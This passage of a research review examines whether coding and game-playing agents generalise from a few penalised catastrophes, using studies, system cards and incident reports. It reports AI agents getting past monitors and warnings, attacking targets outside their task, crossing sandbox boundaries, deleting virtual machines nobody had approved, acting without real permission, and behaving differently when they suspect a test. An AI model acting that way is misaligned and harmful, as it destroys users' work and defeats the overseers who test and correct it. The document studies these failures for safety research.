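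### Is it the prediction that helps?

*SafePred* (2026) also uses a language model to predict delayed harm, such as when an agent deletes logs and makes a later audit impossible. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this general approach on four agents in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Each cell in the table gives the result without predictions, then the result with a program that blocked actions the predictor flagged as dangerous. Higher numbers are better.

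| Agent | Office tasks: safety | Office tasks: completion | Household tasks: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents safer on the office tasks, but only one of them completed more household tasks safely. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household ones.

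Some of the safety gain did not depend on correct predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score on the office tasks rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that is stopped often enough causes little harm because it does little, so a safety score alone cannot show that a danger model detects danger.

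Several predictors also detected far fewer risks beyond the next step, where an early warning would matter most. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most steps were safe. For a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 rollouts, a model that never gives a warning is correct on 99.999 per cent of rollouts. A forecast that misses a danger can also make an agent less careful. In one recorded office task, the agent went ahead with its planned action without further checks after a forecast of zero risk.

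## Do agents learn to avoid catastrophes in general from a few penalised examples?

Written examples, chosen starting states and danger models can only cover catastrophes that developers have thought of or found through a search. Suppose an agent can destroy a user's data in 20 equally likely ways, which together occur once in 100,000 rollouts, and training covers five of them. If the agent learns to avoid only those five, the rate falls to about 1 in 133,000. If the same training also makes the other 15 ten times rarer, the rate falls to about 1 in 1.3 million, so most of the benefit depends on how well the agent generalises to the ways that training didn't cover.

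### A rule, a kind of harm or a reason

Suppose training penalizes an agent for typing `rm -rf ~/`. The agent might learn only to never type that command. It might learn to avoid a class of harms, such as deleting a home directory with any familiar command. Or it might learn the reason for the penalty, that it shouldn't destroy things people value and cannot replace, unless they clearly want it to.

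All three lessons produce the same behavior on the training examples. A developer can tell them apart only by testing the agent in new situations:

| Test | Surface rule | Class of harms | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalized command in a new project | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A different command that deletes the home directory | Runs it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A new backup tool whose manual warns that one option permanently erases old copies | Uses the option | Uses the option | Checks first |
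| The penalized command on a disposable machine that its owner wants wiped | Refuses | Refuses | Runs it |

The last test is necessary because an agent that refuses everything would pass the other three. A developer can also invent a tool after training and write two versions of its manual, one in which deleted files can be recovered for 30 days and one in which deletion is permanent. An agent that has learned why actions were penalised should be more careful when deletion is permanent.

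Some of the earlier results suggest that agents can learn to avoid a class of harms. Dai and colleagues trained their defense only on tasks with files, and it also worked on tasks with databases and web shops. But when Sha and colleagues trained a model only on users' requests, it became more vulnerable to instructions hidden in tool outputs.

### New layouts of a familiar danger

The easiest transfer is to the same danger in a new place. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of small grids and counted catastrophes on new ones. Each grid had one goal, worth +1, and one lava square, worth −1. Stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time counted as an acceptable failure.

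Standard deep Q-networks often failed this test. Agents that behaved perfectly on their training grids still stepped into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. In an earlier study that Kenton and colleagues cite, agents generalized perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000.

Two changes made catastrophes much less common. The first was an *ensemble*, in which nine separately trained networks estimated the value of each move and the agent acted on the average. In one grid, an agent using just one of the networks would have stepped into the lava, but the agent using the average avoided it. The second was a classifier that blocked moves it classified as catastrophic. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than those without it, possibly because it blocked some safe moves.

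Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. If nine networks each independently choose a catastrophic move 10 per cent of the time, a majority will choose it about once in 1,100 cases. But networks trained on the same few examples may all have the same gap in what they learned, and then a vote doesn't help.

The researchers also tested ensembles in CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Five agents acting together did no better than one, except that they did slightly better when trained on only ten levels. The researchers suspect that this is because the fatal mistake happens several steps before the agent lands in the lava. Once an agent has jumped badly, it can do nothing in mid-air to save itself.

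The ensemble was more useful for deciding when to ask for help. The researchers gave each situation a warning score

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where μ is the average value that the five agents predict and σ is how much their predictions differ. They measured how well this score predicted catastrophes on 1,000 new levels. After training on ten levels, including the disagreement σ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. No human actually intervened in the experiment, and a warning one step before the lava would usually come too late to change the jump.

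Varied training can also help an agent estimate danger in a new environment. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) let agents fail in a range of safe environments, such as simulators, and trained a model to predict catastrophic states and its own uncertainty. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent planned to avoid actions that might lead to catastrophe. It earned more reward with fewer failures than agents using other methods in tests that included driving and handling objects.

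These agents learned from scratch. A language model has already been trained on text about lava, deleted files and backups, so it may need fewer examples to identify what went wrong.

### Working out a hazard from a few warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how much a language model can infer from very little feedback. The method, EPO-Safe, does not train the model's weights. It rewrites the model's prompt:

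1. The model plans several attempts at a task, following a short list of written rules.
2. After each attempt, it sees its reward and which steps were dangerous, but not why.
3. The model looks for a pattern and rewrites the rules.
4. The next attempts start from the new rules, with no other memory of earlier ones.

Gallego used five games from AI Safety Gridworlds, the family that Çağatan and Zhao used for their reinforcement learning experiments. The table shows the median hidden reward over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the "reward only" version, the model also rewrote its rules but never received a danger warning.

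| Game | Fixed prompt | Reward only | EPO-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Off Switch | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent Supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and Gold | −4 | 44 | 44 |

The model usually found safe behavior within one or two rounds, which Gallego counts as 5 to 15 attempts. The method also worked in five text scenarios about jobs such as migrating a database. False warnings on half of all safe steps reduced the hidden reward by 15 per cent on average, but by 59 per cent in Absent Supervisor.

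In Boat Race, the model behaved safely at first, and rewriting its rules to increase reward made it unsafe. The comparison with the reward-only model somewhat exaggerates the value of the warnings, because that model received a report of no safety warnings after every attempt, even when it had done something dangerous.

Most of the resulting rules are closer to surface rules, though Gallego describes them as correct safety reasoning. In Off Switch, pressing a button marked B stops anyone from interrupting the agent. The model wrote that B was "a dangerous hazard" and never mentioned interruption. If the button had a different letter in the next game, the rule wouldn't apply. Gallego acknowledges that the rules cover only failures the model has experienced.

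The experiment therefore shows that a capable model can identify a hazard from a handful of warnings, but not that a few penalties during reinforcement learning would teach it the same thing by changing its weights. The hazards were also common. In Side Effects, for example, the model with a fixed prompt triggered a warning in about two of every three attempts.

### Training on principles

Another approach is to teach a model general principles and test it on situations unlike those in training. Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) did this for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions such as lying, sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test.

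*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* started with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had already been through alignment training. It trained them further on what a researcher, in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, calls a very general specification. According to a summary of the paper, this training used supervised and reinforcement learning on artificial tasks in which rules conflicted. The models were then tested on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

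According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment*, training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the training affected more than the tasks it used, but 0.4 per cent would still be far too high a rate for catastrophic actions. Later training to make the models more capable eroded the improvement.

The main difficulty is that the models increasingly recognized the evaluations as tests of their alignment. The training may have made them more honest or more alert to signs of a test. Either would lower the measured rate, but only honesty would improve their behavior in ordinary work.

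### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes several tests of whether good behavior carries over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which the model did something it shouldn't have. The first three rows show results at the models' maximum reasoning effort.

| Situation | Unwanted behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety monitor has just blocked a command | Retrying it or getting around the monitor | 5 | 0 |
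| The agent has met a warning or a refusal of access | Finding another way past it | 64 | 19 |
| A very hard cybersecurity problem has an unauthorized target nearby | Attacking that target | 55.4 | 0 |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52 | 0 |

OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra's training had ended, so Astra cannot have trained on them. OpenAI developed the third after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind, but it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks. The fall from 55.4 per cent to zero therefore suggests that Astra learned to avoid a class of harms.

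The improvement may not come from the penalties, because the comparison is between two different models. OpenAI also changed Astra's pre-training data and taught it principles through many varied examples, not just a few. The test with planted targets used only two kinds of target, and OpenAI warns that a result of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

In almost a fifth of rollouts in the warnings test, Astra still looked for a way past a barrier after seeing it. This is harder to explain if Astra had fully learned why it should respect restrictions. Most of these situations had low stakes, so Astra may have judged that the barriers mattered less, which would be worrying if it sometimes misjudged the stakes.

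OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent for Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra. This is weaker evidence of transfer, because OpenAI had trained Astra directly to be careful with consequential actions.

### When nobody states the boundary

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different pattern. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The problems covered only certain targets, but Astra could launch simulated attacks on others, including open-source software projects. Other language models simulated every result, so no real system was at risk.

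Astra attacked targets outside the scope of the task in 60 of 499 rollouts (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The true rate with the explicit rule could be between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 70.

A rule in the prompt made the attacks about 30 times rarer. But an agent that had fully learned the reason for the boundary would not need the rule, because a security test doesn't give anyone permission to attack strangers' software. In a subset of rollouts especially likely to lead to such attacks, Astra considered the scope of the task every time and often went beyond it anyway. Tang and colleagues found that other agents could also recognize a danger and still fail to avoid it.

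A later, less favorable comparison, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) reports an overall rate of 29.2 per cent in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The 12 per cent in OpenAI's card may come from a different set of simulations.

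OpenAI and AISI each gave a model a difficult assignment and tempted it to attack something outside that assignment. OpenAI used planted targets, and AISI used simulations. Astra never made such an attack in OpenAI's test, but in AISI's it did so more often than its predecessor. Either its restraint depends on details of the situation, or it behaved differently because of what it believed about the tests.

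### Evaluation awareness

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes that it is probably being tested. This can make the model look safer than it is, if it behaves well because it expects to be graded, or more dangerous than it is, if it attacks a target because it believes the target is fake. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it.

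Recent models' written reasoning often shows awareness that they may be under evaluation. In Apollo's tests for deception, Astra showed this awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at its highest. At the lower of those settings, the figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7 per cent.

To see how much this matters, let *a* be the share of test rollouts in which the model suspects a test. The measured failure rate is then

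$$r = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}.$$

A developer wants to know *r*<sub>unaware</sub>, the failure rate when the model does not suspect a test, because it is closer to the failure rate in ordinary work. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate in such tests is below about 0.3 per cent. If the model suspected a test half the time, and suspicion always made it behave well, only the other 500 tests are informative about *r*<sub>unaware</sub>, and the limit rises to 0.6 per cent. If it suspected a test 95 per cent of the time, only 50 are informative, and the limit is about 6 per cent.

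This calculation is pessimistic, since a model may mention that it could be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. OpenAI therefore also measures *oversight gaming*, in which the model's reasoning about oversight appears to change its behavior in a way that undermines the test. But this measure depends on what the model writes, and a model can recognize a test without saying so. When that happens, the share of informative tests is smaller than it appears.

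Real incidents make it doubtful that models misbehave only in tests that really are fake. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI could not at first establish how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. In OpenAI's card, AISI also notes that models from other companies have wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then gone beyond the scope of their task. An agent that attacks only targets it believes to be fake can therefore still attack real ones.

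### What an agent must assume to avoid untried catastrophes

Experiments can show whether a particular agent has generalized, but not what makes generalization possible, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot know whether an untried action is safe. In their model, it can instead ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

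The agent faces *T* situations in turn. Let μ<sub>t</sub> be the probability that its action in situation *t* avoids catastrophe. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these numbers. The researchers compare this with the mentor's probability:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}} - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{agent}}.$$

They want this difference, called the *regret*, to approach zero as *T* grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of situations. This is a stricter goal than a low average rate of catastrophe. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per task has a low average rate, but its chance of completing a million tasks without a catastrophe is only about 1 in 22,000.

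The central assumption is *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For situations *x* and *x*′,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here π<sup>m</sup>(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, the right-hand side measures the distance between the situations, and *L* limits how quickly the danger can grow with that distance.

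This assumption is not enough by itself. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an agent that learns the safe action in one section cannot infer it for the others.

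For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent faces a million situations but asks for help only 100 times. It then has to guess in at least 99 per cent of the sections, and half its guesses are wrong. A wrong action has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes about 500,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

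A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behavior is also simple enough to learn. Formally, it must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. (For some of these classes, the situations must also be sufficiently random.) The researchers' algorithm then works as follows:

1. It assigns a weight to each candidate policy.
2. Now and then, it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of policies that would have acted differently.
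3. Otherwise, it uses the weights to choose a policy and sees which action that policy recommends.
4. If the current situation is too far from any stored one in which the mentor took that action, it asks for help and stores the answer.
5. If a stored situation is close enough, it takes the recommended action.

Learning the mentor's policy keeps mistakes infrequent, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to

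$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T.$$

This shrinks very slowly when situations are complicated. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, the value for ten million situations is about 0.005 when *n* is 1, but 0.46 when *n* is 10. Halving the latter takes about two million times as many situations. The theorem explains what makes safe learning possible, but it doesn't give a useful failure rate for a coding agent.

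Some assumption about similarity is unavoidable. If every action except the mentor's were certain to cause a catastrophe, even in situations that look familiar, the agent would have to copy the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general without asking the mentor too often, even under conditions that make ordinary learning possible. They suggest that other assumptions, such as suitable prior beliefs about the world, might replace local generalization.

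Whether local generalization helps a coding agent depends on which situations the agent treats as similar. The faulty machine in the earlier examples differs from an ordinary one in a single setting, but copying the mentor's cleanup from the ordinary machine would be catastrophic on the faulty one. Local generalization is useful here only if the agent represents the machines by what a command would destroy, so that they are far apart. An agent that had learned a surface rule, rather than the reason behind it, would compare the machines by how they look and treat them as nearly the same.

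The agent also has to wait for the mentor's answer. In AISI's simulations, Astra often tried to get the user's permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of those cases, it recognised the messages as automated in its reasoning.

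## How well have these methods worked in released coding agents?

Since late 2025, OpenAI has trained its Codex coding agents to avoid destroying users' work and published test scores for this behavior. The scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.90 for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. In July 2026, users of the next model, GPT-5.6, reported that it had wiped their home directories.

### A simulated user who edits the same files

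People often work on a project at the same time as an agent. Suppose the user adds a function to a file the agent is rewriting. The agent finds a change it didn't make, takes it for an error and runs `git reset --hard`. This command makes Git, which stores past versions of the project, return every file it tracks to the last stored version. The user loses the new function if they hadn't yet stored it in Git.

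OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore had a second model play a user who made conflicting edits during the agent's reinforcement learning rollouts, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them.

The simulated user deliberately creates a hazardous state. In an ordinary training task nobody else touches the files, so *h*, the probability of reaching this hazard, is close to zero. The simulated user raises *h* to nearly 1, and *v* is also 1 because the reward depends on whether the edits survive. The conflict arises in the middle of the agent's own work, whereas a reset would start the rollout from a saved conflict.

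Destructive actions were also common enough for the model to learn from. If GPT-5-Codex's score of 0.66 means that it destroyed something in 34 per cent of tests, and training tasks were about as hard, then more than 99 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain both good and bad responses. Even at a score of 0.90, about 81 per cent would.

OpenAI describes rewarding the agent for keeping the edits rather than penalizing it for reverting them. The two are equivalent in group-relative training, because only differences in reward within the group matter. Either one alone would favor an agent that leaves the project untouched, so training also has to reward the agent for finishing its task.

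### What the scores measure

OpenAI's test places a user's changes and data where the agent's work could destroy them, then checks whether they are still intact. A newer test asks the agent to undo its own changes after a long rollout while leaving the user's changes alone. The table gives the scores on both tests, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work when undoing its own | Undoes its own work perfectly |
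|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

It is hard to tell from these scores how much the simulated user helped. OpenAI first described it in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. But GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained 0.04 over its predecessor. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, which gained only 0.01.

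The biggest gain, 0.12, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the Codex command-line program also included new instructions for the agent to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The gain could come from the instructions, the training or a more capable model. The cards also don't give the number of tests. With 200 tests per model, chance could easily explain a difference of 0.01, but probably not one of 0.12.

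Every test contains a hazard, so the score measures how the agent behaves when it meets one, not how often it does harm in ordinary work. If a user's edits conflict with the agent's in one task in 1,000, raising the score from 0.66 to 0.90 lowers the rate of lost edits from about 1 in 2,900 tasks to 1 in 10,000. That is a useful improvement for a fairly common accident, but the scores provide no estimate for accidents the test doesn't include, such as deleting a home directory.

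A model can improve at one skill while getting worse at another, even when both concern a user's edits. From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 to 0.88, while the score for preserving the user's work during an undo fell from 0.18 to 0.08. OpenAI deliberately made the undo test difficult, but that does not explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

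OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training aimed at this problem, in which agents had to revert their own changes after long rollouts and protect the work of a simulated user. GPT-5.5 undid its own work perfectly about three times as often as GPT-5.4. It was only slightly better than GPT-5.4 at preserving the user's work, and still failed in about four out of ten tests.

OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue real internal coding tasks. Both took severity-3 actions, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in about 0.01 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 had the best score yet for avoiding destructive actions, but it was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own.

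### GPT-5.6 and the home directory

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the models to avoid overwriting users' work instead of relying on extra cautious instructions. On a test of this behavior, the largest model, Sol, did almost as well as GPT-5.5. It scored slightly lower on avoiding overwrites and equally well on a combined measure that also requires the agent to finish a difficult task.

The results were less favorable on the replayed internal tasks, where Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did when continuing the same tasks. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. It suspected that the increase came partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and noticed that instructions to keep going could make the problem worse.

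In one internal case, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

OpenAI published these findings on July 9. A week later, in the post that Willison quotes, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 most often deleted users' files when the user had turned on full-access mode and Codex was running without its sandbox or auto review. The sandbox normally prevents the agent from changing anything outside the current project, and auto review checks risky commands and can reject them.

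Sottiaux did not give the commands behind the failed attempt to redirect `$HOME`, but the mistake is easy to make. An agent can set `HOME` to a temporary folder in one shell so that a program leaves its files there. The new value applies only in that shell and in programs started from it. If the agent later runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in a fresh shell to clean up, the variable has its usual value and the command deletes the user's home directory.

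The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac's home directory while using Codex, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Codex was running in a highly autonomous mode, in which the main agent can hand work to sub-agents. A sub-agent assigned to review the work got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf` on the real home directory. Shumer stopped the command partway through.

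Other losses did not involve `$HOME`. eWeek describes a case in which destructive tests emptied a database's tables, and the agent said it had run them by mistake.

### Narrow learning, a different mistake or more exposure?

One explanation is that the training generalized too narrowly. It taught the agent to leave a user's edits alone inside a project, but an agent could learn that perfectly and still not check what a variable refers to before deleting it. The virtual machine case fits this explanation well. Sol had the names of the machines the user specified and deleted others anyway, so it had not learned more broadly that it needs permission to destroy things.

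The `$HOME` deletions look like a different kind of mistake from reverting a user's edit, which the agent can see and decides to discard. An agent that deletes `$HOME` after trying to redirect it may believe it is removing its own temporary folder. Caring more about the user's files would not correct that belief. Printing the path before every recursive delete would, but the simulated user did not directly reward that habit.

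Coding agents had also made mistakes about paths before. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes how a misplaced backslash turned a script for removing temporary Python folders into one that erased a drive. In the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* on OpenAI's forum, a user of an earlier Codex model reported losing about 700 GB after asking it to delete unnecessary files in a project folder.

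Anthropic's agents have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a collision between variables. Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8. The switch may have contributed, because a model that takes over in the middle of a task has to work with variables and plans that another model left behind.

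These are individual reports, mostly from the people affected, and they can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen. But they involve several models from two companies, so the accidents are unlikely to all result from something peculiar to GPT-5.6's training.

The nature of the mistake may also explain why OpenAI's tests gave no specific warning of it. Sol's written reasoning describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's did, so OpenAI's monitor can detect deliberate destruction more easily. But if Sol mistakenly believes it is cleaning up a temporary folder, its reasoning describes a harmless cleanup. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to detect that the command doesn't match the reasoning.

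The monitor is also weaker on kinds of misbehavior that its instructions don't describe. It recognized 97.6 per cent of known severity-3 cases in a test on 21 real transcripts. When OpenAI removed the description of the relevant category, the monitor still rated 95 per cent of severity-3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. At the time, OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4.

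More unprotected use would produce more reports even if the model were no more dangerous. Suppose an agent wipes a home directory once in ten million unprotected tasks. If users run a million such tasks a day, this happens every ten days on average, and at five million a day it happens every two days. OpenAI has not said how many tasks users ran in full-access mode, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from a handful of reports.

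Exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because Sol took more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5 when both faced the same situations in OpenAI's replayed tasks. Those actions included many kinds of overreach besides deletion, so the replay does not show that Sol was more likely to mishandle `$HOME`.

The most plausible explanation combines all three causes: the agent made a factual mistake that its training did not cover, it had not learned to check before doing something irreversible, and full-access mode let the command run. A developer could separate these causes by running GPT-5.5 and Sol many times on a machine with a realistic home directory, using a task likely to make the agent redirect `$HOME`. If both models deleted the directory equally often, exposure would explain the additional reports. If Sol stopped deleting it once told where `$HOME` pointed, the factual mistake would be the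 cause.

### How OpenAI responded

The measures OpenAI announced in July were mostly changes to the software around the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's plan to update the instructions Codex gives the model, guide more users towards safer permission settings and add more safeguards. According to Techzine, Sottiaux also promised a detailed account of the causes.

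OpenAI changed the instructions just after training GPT-5.6 to need fewer of them. The earlier cautious instructions may have prevented some accidents that the overwrite test didn't include. But at least some of those instructions concerned conflicting edits, so they might not have helped with `$HOME`.

By August, Codex checked the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had closed off one way users could turn on full-access mode by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which credits The Decoder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a short unsigned summary, adds that OpenAI told the agent not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened its automatic checks and used further reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behavior. The additional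 training is the least certain of these changes because the summary cites no source for it and doesn't describe the tasks or rewards.

If OpenAI did retrain the model, Codex users did not benefit immediately. OpenAI released an updated Sol for ChatGPT on August 6, but Codex kept the July version, according to OpenAI's card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). The card has no section on destructive actions.

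The combination of fixes makes it hard to tell what the training achieved. Suppose the new check stops 99 per cent of mistaken deletions, and half of the users in full-access mode return to the sandbox. The number of lost home directories then falls by a factor of 200, even though the model makes the mistake as often as before. This is good for users, but a fall in reports would not show that the model had learned anything.

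The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, took destructive actions in 0.0 per cent of cases in OpenAI's tests on the simulated workplace applications described above, compared with 2.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. A model as destructive as Sol would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a destructive action, and about a 0.3 per cent chance of completing 200. A few hundred runs without a destructive action would be strong evidence that Astra is better than Sol. But by the rule of three, even 1,000 such runs would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below about 1 in 330.

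Like Astra's other workplace results, this one may only show that the training worked in situations similar to those used in training. The replay of 54,218 internal tasks provides broader evidence of improvement but little evidence about deletions. Neither result comes from a comparison in which only the safety training differed.

Reports of damage have continued with this generation of models. In the GitHub bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger says that GPT-6 Sol, a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol, broke the system that manages a server's services when asked to restart the server. The user puts the cost at over $10,000. The report is unconfirmed, but the damage it alleges is again much more serious than a conflict over edited files.

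### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two kinds of test for destructive actions. One uses a synthetic backend, which stands in for the real systems that an agent would change. The other resamples transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A synthetic backend lets testers include things that would be too valuable to destroy in reality. Resampling real transcripts keeps the mix of situations closer to ordinary use, as OpenAI's replays do, but includes few situations in which the agent could cause a catastrophe.

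A more recent result concerns agents that cross the boundary of a sandbox. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives these rates:

| Model | Scenarios in which it crossed the boundary |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
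| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5. This matters for deletions because an agent that stays inside its sandbox cannot wipe a home directory outside it. But the test measures whether the model tries to use things it shouldn't, so an agent that confuses two folders might do well on it and still delete the wrong one.

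A rate of 3.1 per cent, or about 1 in 32, would be far too high for catastrophic actions in ordinary work. The weakened sandbox makes crossings more likely than normal, so the figure is useful mainly for comparing models. Even that comparison is uncertain, because Mythos 5.2's output expressed suspicion of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models.

Claude users have also reported large losses. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, one developer's Claude Code session reportedly erased 48,000 files in less than two minutes, or about 466 per second. OpenAI recommends that people supervise its coding agents, especially on long tasks, but at that speed someone who takes ten seconds to react would lose more than 4,000 files. Supervision works better if the agent has to ask before it deletes anything.

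### What the companies do not disclose

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of the rewards or penalties it uses to discourage destructive actions, or the share of training rollouts that contain a hazard. So outsiders can't check whether training includes enough bad outcomes for the agents to learn from, or whether the ordinary task reward outweighs the penalty for a risky shortcut.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of the same model trained with and without the simulated user, with everything else unchanged. If the true scores were 0.75 and 0.70, about 1,250 tests of each version would give OpenAI an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is a small number compared with the more than 54,000 tasks OpenAI replayed for a single system card, although the second training run could be expensive.

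The same comparison would be much harder for the deletion of home directories. If the agent did this in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, OpenAI would need about 4.7 million ordinary rollouts of each version to detect with the same reliability that training had halved the rate. A more practical test would run both versions in situations where the deletion is likely, such as on a machine where the agent has already redirected `$HOME`.
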